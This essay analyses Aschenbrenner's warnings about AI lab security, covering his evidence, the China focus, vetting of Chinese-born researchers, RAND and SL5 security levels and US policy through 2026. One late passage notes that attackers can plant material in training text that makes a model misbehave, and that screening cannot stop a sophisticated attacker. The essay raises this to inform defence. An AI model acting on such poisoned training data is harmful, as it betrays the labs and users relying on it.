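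So we can't use his financial interests or his sincerity to judge whether he went too far. Brito and Watkins' objections to the cyber alarm suggest four better tests: whether outsiders can check the evidence, whether the essay presents the worst case as its forecast, whether it uses comparisons with war in place of evidence, and whether he chose the remedy before doing the analysis.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

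Brito and Watkins complain that the loudest warnings relied on unnamed officials, and that some of the claims outsiders could check were wrong. In *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake suggested that a computer worm had contributed to the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast, and that hackers had caused one in Brazil in 2007. Official inquiries ruled out malicious software in the American blackout and attributed the Brazilian one to soot on insulators. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, was the kind of evidence Brito and Watkins wanted, because anyone with the skill could examine its code.

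Nobody outside the labs could check Aschenbrenner's account of conditions inside them in June 2024. The claims of his that people could check held up better than Clarke's. Aschenbrenner overstated what Google DeepMind had admitted and what Linwei Ding had taken from Google, but both cases involved real weaknesses.

He quotes the FBI director's remark that China's hacking operation is larger than that of "every major nation combined". This statistic deserves more caution, because it measures China's effort, not its success against AI labs. Brito and Watkins similarly criticised officials for citing how often outsiders probed Pentagon computers, since a probe is like trying a doorknob to see whether it is locked. CITP replied that if someone rattles your doorknob thousands of times a day, you live in a bad neighbourhood. Frequent attempts are a good reason to improve security, but they don't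 show that any have succeeded.

Brito and Watkins also warn about claims that seem to gain support through repetition. In 2002 Vice President Cheney cited as evidence a New York Times story about Iraqi aluminium tubes that came from anonymous officials in his own administration. The repetition of claims about lab security is a milder case. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* repeats the claim that AI companies are far from state-proof security and cites Aschenbrenner, but it also cites RAND, which did its own interviews.

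His description of the labs did badly on this test when he published it, because readers had to take his word for it. His more general claim, that the labs could not stop a determined state, did well. RAND supported it at the time, and Anthropic has since excluded some state attacks from its security standard.

### Forecasting the worst case

Aschenbrenner states his main forecast with two levels of confidence. In the middle of the chapter, he says that without better security America "may well" supply China with the key breakthroughs in the next 12 to 24 months. At the beginning and end, he says that it will, but gives no additional evidence for the stronger claim. Kannegieter noticed the same habit elsewhere in the essays, where caveats such as "the error bars are large" accompany much more definite headline claims.

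Realists, who explain foreign policy by states' need for security in a world without a higher authority, have a reasonable defence of such warnings. According to Thrall and Cramer, realists hold that leaders must pay attention to the worst case because they can never be sure what a rival intends. On this view, apparent exaggeration is often an honest disagreement about probabilities, which only hindsight can settle.

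This defence works well for model weights. If a lab needs four years to build strong security and an all-out attack might come in three, it should start now even if the attack is fairly unlikely. But predicting that a leak will happen within two years takes a different kind of evidence from justifying precautions against one. Aschenbrenner was therefore right to ask the labs to prepare for the worst case, and wrong to present the leak of their methods as practically certain. China did soon have reasoning models, but nobody has shown that a leak was the cause.

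### Comparisons with the bomb

Situational Awareness compares the theft of model weights to the Nazis getting a duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. It argues that the labs' secrets should be protected as closely as the blueprints for the B-21 bomber, and says those secrets will determine the outcome of a third world war.

Brito and Watkins show how such language can mislead. Before the Iraq war, the Bush administration spoke of "weapons of mass destruction", a phrase that combined nuclear weapons with far less destructive chemical and biological ones. Evidence that Iraq might have chemical or biological weapons then made it seem likelier to have nuclear ones. The phrase "AGI secrets" can mislead in the same way, because it covers both training methods that existed in 2024 and breakthroughs that nobody had yet made. If labs are careless with the existing methods, we have good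 reason to expect them to be careless with the later ones, but no evidence that the later ones will decide a war.

The comparison with a duplicated bomb is also flawed, because a bomb is ready to use, while whoever steals a model needs chips, electricity and engineers to get much out of it. A narrower comparison with the bomb's history is more useful. Like the physicists of 1940, AI researchers came from a culture of open publication and had to decide what to keep secret before they knew what it was worth.

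The analogies add nothing to the evidence that labs were insecure. Whether they fit the stakes depends on the essay's forecast of superintelligence, which was mostly speculation in 2024. They look less strained since the National Security Agency's warning about encryption in December 2026, but the threat it described is still much smaller than one that could decide a world war.

### The remedy and the missing steps

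US agencies are supposed to justify a new regulation by showing that the market fails, comparing alternatives and weighing costs against benefits. Brito and Watkins ask the same of anyone who wants the government to intervene in cybersecurity. They criticise an influential think-tank commission for simply asserting that market forces would never provide enough security.

Aschenbrenner makes a better case for market failure than the commission does, because his tragedy-of-the-commons argument explains why it would happen. Brito and Watkins would answer that a company will pay for security if its own losses from theft would be large enough. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $2 billion and the rest of the country another $8 billion. The lab would pay $1 billion to prevent it without being told to, but it wouldn't pay $5 billion, although the country would want it to. Aschenbrenner's case needs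 security to cost more than the lab would lose but less than the country as a whole would lose. He gives no figures, though the demanding measures he lists make such a cost plausible.

He doesn't compare his remedy with alternatives such as binding standards, outside inspections or fines, and he only guesses at the cost of security. He has a decent argument that companies will underinvest in security, but he settles on his remedy too quickly.

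### Does the warning help to start the race?

Deogin (2024), a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection in *Against Aschenbrenner*, arguing that Aschenbrenner's talk of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

The argument uses securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. The audience will then accept measures it would otherwise reject. Deogin gives the example of a power station whose pollution kills ten people a year in a neighbouring country. Nobody expects that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile killed five of its people, bombing the launch site would seem a natural response.

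Nathan Sears, a political scientist, studied how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the hole in the ozone layer. According to Deogin, Sears found that they tended to fail when they treated a threat as a national one, because each then sought an advantage over the others. After the Second World War, for example, they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. They did better on the ozone layer, where they accepted that the danger was shared. Deogin counts 31 uses of "national security" in Situational Awareness and six of "humanity". Deogin also says that Aschenbrenner barely considers pausing AI development, which he dismisses as "clearly not the way".

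Applied to lab security, the argument would be that Aschenbrenner convinces Washington that the labs' secrets will decide America's survival, and Washington puts them under guard. Beijing would conclude that the secrets must be worth having, so it would spy harder and spend more on its own AI. Washington would see the spying and spending as proof that it was right, and neither government would then dare to slow down.

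Aschenbrenner's essays add to this worry. They call it a "saving grace" that China's leaders probably did not yet grasp what advanced AI would mean, yet the essays themselves explain it publicly. However, there is no public evidence that Beijing changed its policy because of them, and DeepSeek was working on the training methods behind its reasoning model before they appeared.

Sears's history is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the language caused the failures. Governments may have talked about national survival because they were already bitter rivals. Ozone-destroying chemicals were also much easier to give up than nuclear weapons. And we can learn little from a word count about a text meant to persuade American officials.

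The best reply is that a warning can change behaviour and still be true. If a newspaper reports that a bank's vault doesn't lock, the report may attract thieves, but the vault was already unlocked. Similarly, how Aschenbrenner wrote about China doesn't affect whether thousands of people could read OpenAI's methods in 2024. An international agreement to slow down would also need secure labs, because a model that is easy to steal could end up with a government that hadn't signed.

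Deogin accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights may be useful, and says that governments could pursue both through ordinary politics. The objection therefore counts against Aschenbrenner's call for a national race and his neglect of cooperation, but it does not challenge his account of the labs' weaknesses.

### Why China, and who else

China is the obvious country to name. It hacks on a large scale and has a record of industrial espionage, including the case of an MSS officer convicted of trying to steal aircraft engine secrets. Its AI companies are also the closest rivals to the American ones, about half a year behind. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that other powers have probably penetrated the labs too, but singles out China because it also has the engineers, energy and chips to compete. Iran might steal a training method as easily,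 but it could do far less with it.

Some scholars once thought fears of China were exaggerated. Lindsay (2014), in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, argued that Western cyber capabilities outmatched China's and that Beijing gained too much from an open internet to seriously undermine it. His warning that exaggerated fears breed mistrust between the United States and China still applies, but his comparison of Western and Chinese capabilities is more than a decade old and predates frontier AI models.

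Besides China, Aschenbrenner mentions Russia, Iran, North Korea, "terrorist groups and every crazy dictator". He also points out that America tries to stop nuclear proliferation even to countries with far smaller arsenals. But he names only China in his forecast, and readers are likely to remember the forecast. The table lists some of the thieves they may overlook.

| Who else might steal | Likely aim | Closest public case | Useful protection |
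|---|---|---|---|
| Another state | Catching up; learning about American plans | The Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, though no state role is proven | Sweeps of meeting rooms |
| Criminals and lone hackers | Money or reputation | OpenAI's intruder of 2023, if he was a private individual | Secure chat systems |
| Competing companies | Saving research time | xAI's lawsuit against an engineer who left for OpenAI | Limits on who knows each project |
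| Insiders acting for themselves | A better job or their own company | Linwei Ding, on the judge's reading of the evidence | Review of download records |

The essay's focus on China makes little difference to technical defences. RAND ranks attackers by skill and resources, not by country, and a limit on outgoing data slows a Russian thief as much as a Chinese one. The focus matters much more when a company decides which of its own employees to suspect.

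### What the focus could do to Chinese-born researchers

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors soon used it against university scientists whom they accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions. In 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, 130 of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped their best-known case, against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2022, and the department ended the programme a month later. Its head of national security said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions, but that the programme had fostered a harmful perception of bias.

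Around the same time, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to do research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving end up staying. University scientists also differ from employees of AI labs, who expect to keep secrets. But even a much smaller effect would hurt the labs, which depend heavily on researchers from China.

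There is little evidence from the labs themselves. OpenAI's clampdown in 2025 raised concerns about xenophobia, but no lab has published figures showing whether it now hires fewer Chinese-born researchers. The same year, the researcher Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind and wrote that his objection to Anthropic's statements about China accounted for about 40 per cent of his reasons for leaving. He stayed in the American industry, but a researcher who goes to a lab in Beijing takes his knowledge of his old lab's methods with him, so suspicion could cause the kind of leak it was meant to prevent.

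Kannegieter warned in 2024 that leaders who believed the race was existential might restrict foreign researchers' participation. Aschenbrenner doesn't propose this, but he wants intense vetting and security clearances for everyone who does the research. The American government normally gives clearances only to citizens, so his plan would exclude Chinese-born researchers who aren't citizens, along with Canadians and Indians, unless the government made exceptions.

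The case for vetting itself is strong. Banks and defence contractors check their employees, and few people call that persecution. Companies also have legitimate reasons to ask about China, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services and officials can threaten relatives who still live there. An employee in that position may be entirely loyal and still need protection, which a company can't provide if it never asks.

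Vetting only Chinese-born employees would work badly even if they posed a higher risk. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 380 of them born in China, and that three in every 1,000 Chinese-born employees would steal secrets, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. The lab should expect about 1.1 thieves among its Chinese-born employees and 0.6 among the rest. If it checked only the Chinese-born employees, it would miss about a third of the thieves and put roughly 379 innocent people under suspicion to find one. It would do better to check everyone who can reach the most valuable secrets, and to ask each of them about debts, outside jobs, foreign funding and pressure on their families.

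## Is government-level security needed, and would it work?

Aschenbrenner left the details of his remedy to people with security clearances, but in Situational Awareness he listed what he expected it to include. Most items closely match measures that RAND recommends, though not all of those measures belong to RAND's highest security level.

| What Aschenbrenner asks for | Closest RAND measure | Could a company do it alone? |
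|---|---|---|
| Data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases | SL5: weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone | Mostly, though not against an armed raid by a state |
| The same for the computers that serve users | No full equivalent; SL5 exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation | Not while it serves the public online |
| Research staff in secure rooms for classified work | SL5: protection equal to that for Top Secret material | It can build the rooms but not accredit them officially |
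| Vetting, clearances and integrity tests | SL3: background checks; SL4: integrity tests | Checks and tests, yes; clearances, no |
| Encrypted computing and scrutiny of the hardware supply chain | SL4: chips that shield weights in use; SL5: a few extremely reliable suppliers | Only with the chipmakers' help |
| Several people's approval to run any code | SL3: two people approve changes to sensitive code | Yes |
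| Strict limits on outside software | SL5: software from in-house or extremely reliable sources | Yes, slowly |
| Constant attack tests by the NSA | SL4: testers with experience of intelligence agencies | It can hire former officers, but not the agency |

Aschenbrenner asks for more security than RAND does on the computers that serve users. He expects the labs to have more computers serving users than training models, and to run automated AI researchers on them once such researchers exist, so thieves could steal the weights from there.

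### What a company can't buy

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has tried to work out how close private companies can get to SL5. The group's members include decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, who don't necessarily endorse it.

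Companies fall short most clearly in vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a questionnaire modelled on the SF-86, the form Americans fill in to apply for a security clearance. For the top two levels, the company would also interview candidates and their references. They call this the strongest feasible private substitute for a clearance, but doubt that it is enough. A company can use only sources legally open to private employers, so it could miss a candidate's meeting with a foreign intelligence officer that a government investigator might discover.

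Intelligence agencies also have information about attackers that they can share only with people who hold clearances. If the NSA learned that the MSS had found a flaw in a particular network switch, a lab's security chief without a clearance might not hear of it until the manufacturer had fixed it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes faster clearances for key people in the industry and regular threat reports.

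Aschenbrenner also wants leakers to face prison. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, but prosecutors have to prove that each document was a secret, and the jury in the Linwei Ding case found that they had done so for only 15 of 112 documents. If the labs' methods were classified, prosecutors would not have to prove that the methods had commercial value. The threat of prison would probably discourage gossip more than it would deter a spy who planned to leave for China before anyone noticed the theft.

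Some equipment is also available only to the government and its contractors, including the network encryption devices that the NSA certifies to its highest standard and chips from the Pentagon's trusted suppliers. A contract would be enough to give a lab access to both, so the government could share them without running the lab.

### Why SL5 is so hard to reach

A computer that answers customers needs an outside connection, and a thief could use it to send out weights disguised as answers. For researchers who run their own code on a model, one of RAND's options is to cap the data they can take out each year at less than 1 per cent of the size of the model's weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that cap averages about 630 bytes per second. A cluster that serves customers might send out 4 megabytes per second, about 6,000 times as much.

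RAND recommends developing sealed hardware that holds the weights, runs the model and releases only its answers. Banks keep encryption keys in similar devices, which use a key without revealing it.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding customers. Their network has no outside connection. It keeps the models in "weight enclaves", each of which occupies a single building and runs only tested and signed software. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Researchers run their experiments elsewhere on the isolated network.

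This suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for AI research, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to become more valuable than selling access to the model. A lab that depends on subscriptions would have to keep its best model internal and sell a weaker one. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said it was an open question whether a model could serve users at all at SL5.

The design also makes it harder to train one model in several places. Enclaves can't connect to each other over a network, so any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates by courier once a day, but they call this speculative and say that training across several sites might not be feasible.

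Many of the labs' computers are in buildings owned by cloud companies. Thiergart and colleagues want the walls, floor and ceiling to form an unbroken barrier, with no windows and with shielding against the faint signals that electronics give off. They also want two people with the company's highest clearance present at all times, and an escort for everyone else, including the building owner's technicians. A cloud company would struggle to do all this in a building it shares among many customers. Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against an operation that a state has made a top priority.

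The government can't easily solve the hardware problem either. *America's Superintelligence Project* points out that key data centre components come from China, that most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, and that moving this production to the United States would take years. A government project that bought the same parts would face the same risk of hidden back doors. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on another processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips' protections don't cover physical attacks. A lab can't add the missing protections after buying the chips, because they have to be built into the design.

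Strict security slows research because staff must wait for approval, can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and can't move data freely. Safety research may suffer most, because testing whether a model deceives its makers or studying its inner workings often requires broad access to the newest model. Replacing popular outside software with in-house versions may also leave more flaws undetected, since only a few colleagues will have checked the new code, compared with thousands of programmers for the original.

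Thiergart said in *Security* that American clearances take too long for the AI industry, that the strict compartments typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The labs also employ many foreigners in positions they could not easily fill with Americans. She concluded that the industry should adapt government methods where it can and invent new ones where it can't. If she is right, extending the existing clearance system to the labs, as Aschenbrenner proposes, could drive away some of the people whose work it is supposed to protect.

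Even a lab with a perfectly isolated network has to let in huge amounts of outside text to train its models, and an attacker can plant material in that text that makes a model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all incoming data in a separate area and screening it, but they admit that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker. So a lab could keep its weights from the MSS and still be sabotaged.

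### How long it would take, and what it would cost

RAND estimated in 2024 that the hardest measures might take about five years. If Washington had begun when Aschenbrenner published, it might not have reached SL5 until about mid-2029, two years after he expected AGI. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029.

Neither the Task Force nor RAND gives a total cost. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with private companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. A pilot site could also take in a model whose dangers were discovered only after training.

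Both Nevo and the Task Force want to make SL5 available before deciding whether to use it. The Task Force wants a lab to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to. This answers part of the objection that security slows research, since building a secure site doesn't oblige anyone to work there. But six months is only a target, and Aschenbrenner has a good reason to doubt that a lab could meet it. He thinks security at this level takes repeated practice, and staff who have never worked under the rules will discover all at once the many ways the rules block ordinary work.

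### The government's knowledge and its leaks

Aschenbrenner argues that only the government knows how to protect secrets of national importance. The best evidence is that agencies such as the NSA deal every day with threats that private companies rarely face, and that the NSA knows from its own operations how states break into networks. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. He says commercial testers can't replicate such attacks.

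He also thinks companies lack sufficient motive to protect their models. A foreign state might plant a back door in a model for use in a future war, and the lab's profits wouldn't suffer in the meantime. *America's Superintelligence Project* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders knew China could easily get in but expected at most a minor penalty from the government. The researcher wasn't party to the leaders' discussions, but if the guess is right, a fine might do as much good as a takeover.

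The government's security record is mixed. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken the files of about 22 million people from its personnel office. The files included SF-86 forms, which list relatives, debts and foreign contacts. A lab that used the Task Force's private version would hold similar files on a smaller group, the people a spy would most want to blackmail.

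The NSA has lost secrets too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, copied a huge number of its documents and gave them to journalists. Later an unknown group published a set of NSA hacking tools, and other attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. RAND estimates that WannaCry hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries and that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. The tools were small files that an attacker could use immediately, and in that respect they resembled an AI lab's methods more than its weights.

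Aschenbrenner's preferred comparison, the Manhattan Project, has the same problem. The army guarded Los Alamos and censored its mail, but in 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union notes describing the plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviets tested a close copy four years later.

These cases weaken the argument for SL5 less than they seem to. The personnel office kept its files on an ordinary network, and nobody proposes to store AI weights that way. The suspected December 2026 breaches of networks used by the CIA and FBI can't settle the question until the public knows which networks were involved. Fuchs and Snowden are more relevant, because both had passed official vetting and worked inside guarded organisations. Government security would probably do more to protect weights from hackers than to stop a trusted researcher from giving away a method, the theft Aschenbrenner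 expected first.

A government takeover that merged the labs would create another danger, because a single breach could expose all their secrets. Suppose five labs hold different secrets and each has a 30 per cent chance of losing them. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five labs lose their secrets is about 0.2 per cent. A merged project with a 10 per cent chance of a breach would be a third as likely to be breached as any one lab, but about 40 times as likely to lose everything at once.

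Whoever controlled such a project would hold enormous power. *America's Superintelligence Project* favours much deeper government involvement but warns that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. Such a system would be hard to design in an emergency, which is when Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in.

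### Help without a takeover

The cheapest alternative is for companies to protect themselves as trading firms do, which Aschenbrenner concedes might be enough against ordinary economic espionage. A lab at RAND's SL3 would let no more than 20 people copy weights, block outside services from accessing them, and search its premises for unauthorised devices about once a month. Even with monthly searches, a recorder like the one at OpenAI could go unnoticed for weeks. Thiergart thinks that labs can reach SL4 without the joint effort by industry and government that SL5 needs.

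Better security would be worthwhile even if China's best spies could still get in. Beijing has little interest in letting terrorists have a dangerous model, so it would probably guard a stolen copy, whereas a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. Stopping more types of attackers therefore reduces the number of places a model could end up.

Companies have weak reasons to improve security further on their own, but governments could require it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that labs report their physical and digital protections to the government, that the rules become stricter as models improve, and that intelligence agencies advise companies on reaching SL4 and SL5. A binding standard with outside auditors would also solve the tragedy of the commons that Aschenbrenner describes. It could not require SL5 immediately, because nobody can yet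 build that level of protection and the rule would amount to a ban on the models it covered.

Arnold (2025), a political scientist, has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, but he supports more of it for AI. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in the online national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, he argues that making labs publish their safety measures, as Dario Amodei had proposed, can't stop a spy. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to be open about safety, but the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new methods. The riskiest models would require government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

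Arnold thinks a full Manhattan Project may be unnecessary, and his plan has the advantage of imposing the heaviest burden on only a few companies. But he leaves the hardest decision to a task force, which would have to work out how to measure traits such as "strategic planning capabilities" in order to sort models into tiers. A lab also doesn't know how capable a model will be until after training, and by then dozens of people may already know the method. His evidence that the labs are insecure includes the findings of *America's Superintelligence Project* and Andreessen's remark about Swiss cheese, though his case for the remedy doesn't depend on that remark.

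Nevo's version of government help seems the most practical. The government would pay for research, share classified warnings, test the labs' defences and build a secure site that companies could use while they kept developing their own models. It could later require labs to use the site if a model became dangerous enough, but labs could refuse until then, which is the main weakness. Thiergart suggests rewarding labs that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, which might appeal to companies rushing to build data centres.

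### What Washington has done so far

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Arnold criticised for its light touch on regulation. The plan did recommend that officials help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders, and that agencies write technical standards for high-security AI data centres. But the government wanted those data centres for military and intelligence work, so the standards would not automatically apply to the sites where labs train commercial models.

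The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress in August 2025, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook" of weaknesses, defences and contingency plans for highly sensitive AI systems. Arnold called the bill a critical first step, but said it would work only if the FBI's counterintelligence staff, who are responsible for catching spies on American soil, cooperated. The playbook would share some of the NSA's knowledge of attackers, but the bill as he describes it would not require any lab to follow the advice.

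NIST, the government's standards agency, has also taken a voluntary approach. It planned to publish draft security guidelines for AI systems one use case at a time, starting in the government's 2026 fiscal year, and says organisations don't have to use them. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned labs about a Chinese distillation campaign in September 2026, but their warning didn't cover break-ins.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could give outsiders information about lab security that they now lack, if the audit covers defences against theft. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. California's 2025 disclosure law is binding, but it doesn't set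 a standard for how well labs must protect their model weights.

None of these measures gives lab staff clearances, pays for a secure data centre or requires a company to reach a particular RAND level. From Aschenbrenner's list of state powers, they offer at most some of the government's knowledge, as advice. The labs have partly introduced most of the other items themselves, including two-person approval, stricter vetting and some isolated computers. Work on the hardest items has to start before a dangerous model appears, because the chips and buildings have to be ordered years in advance.
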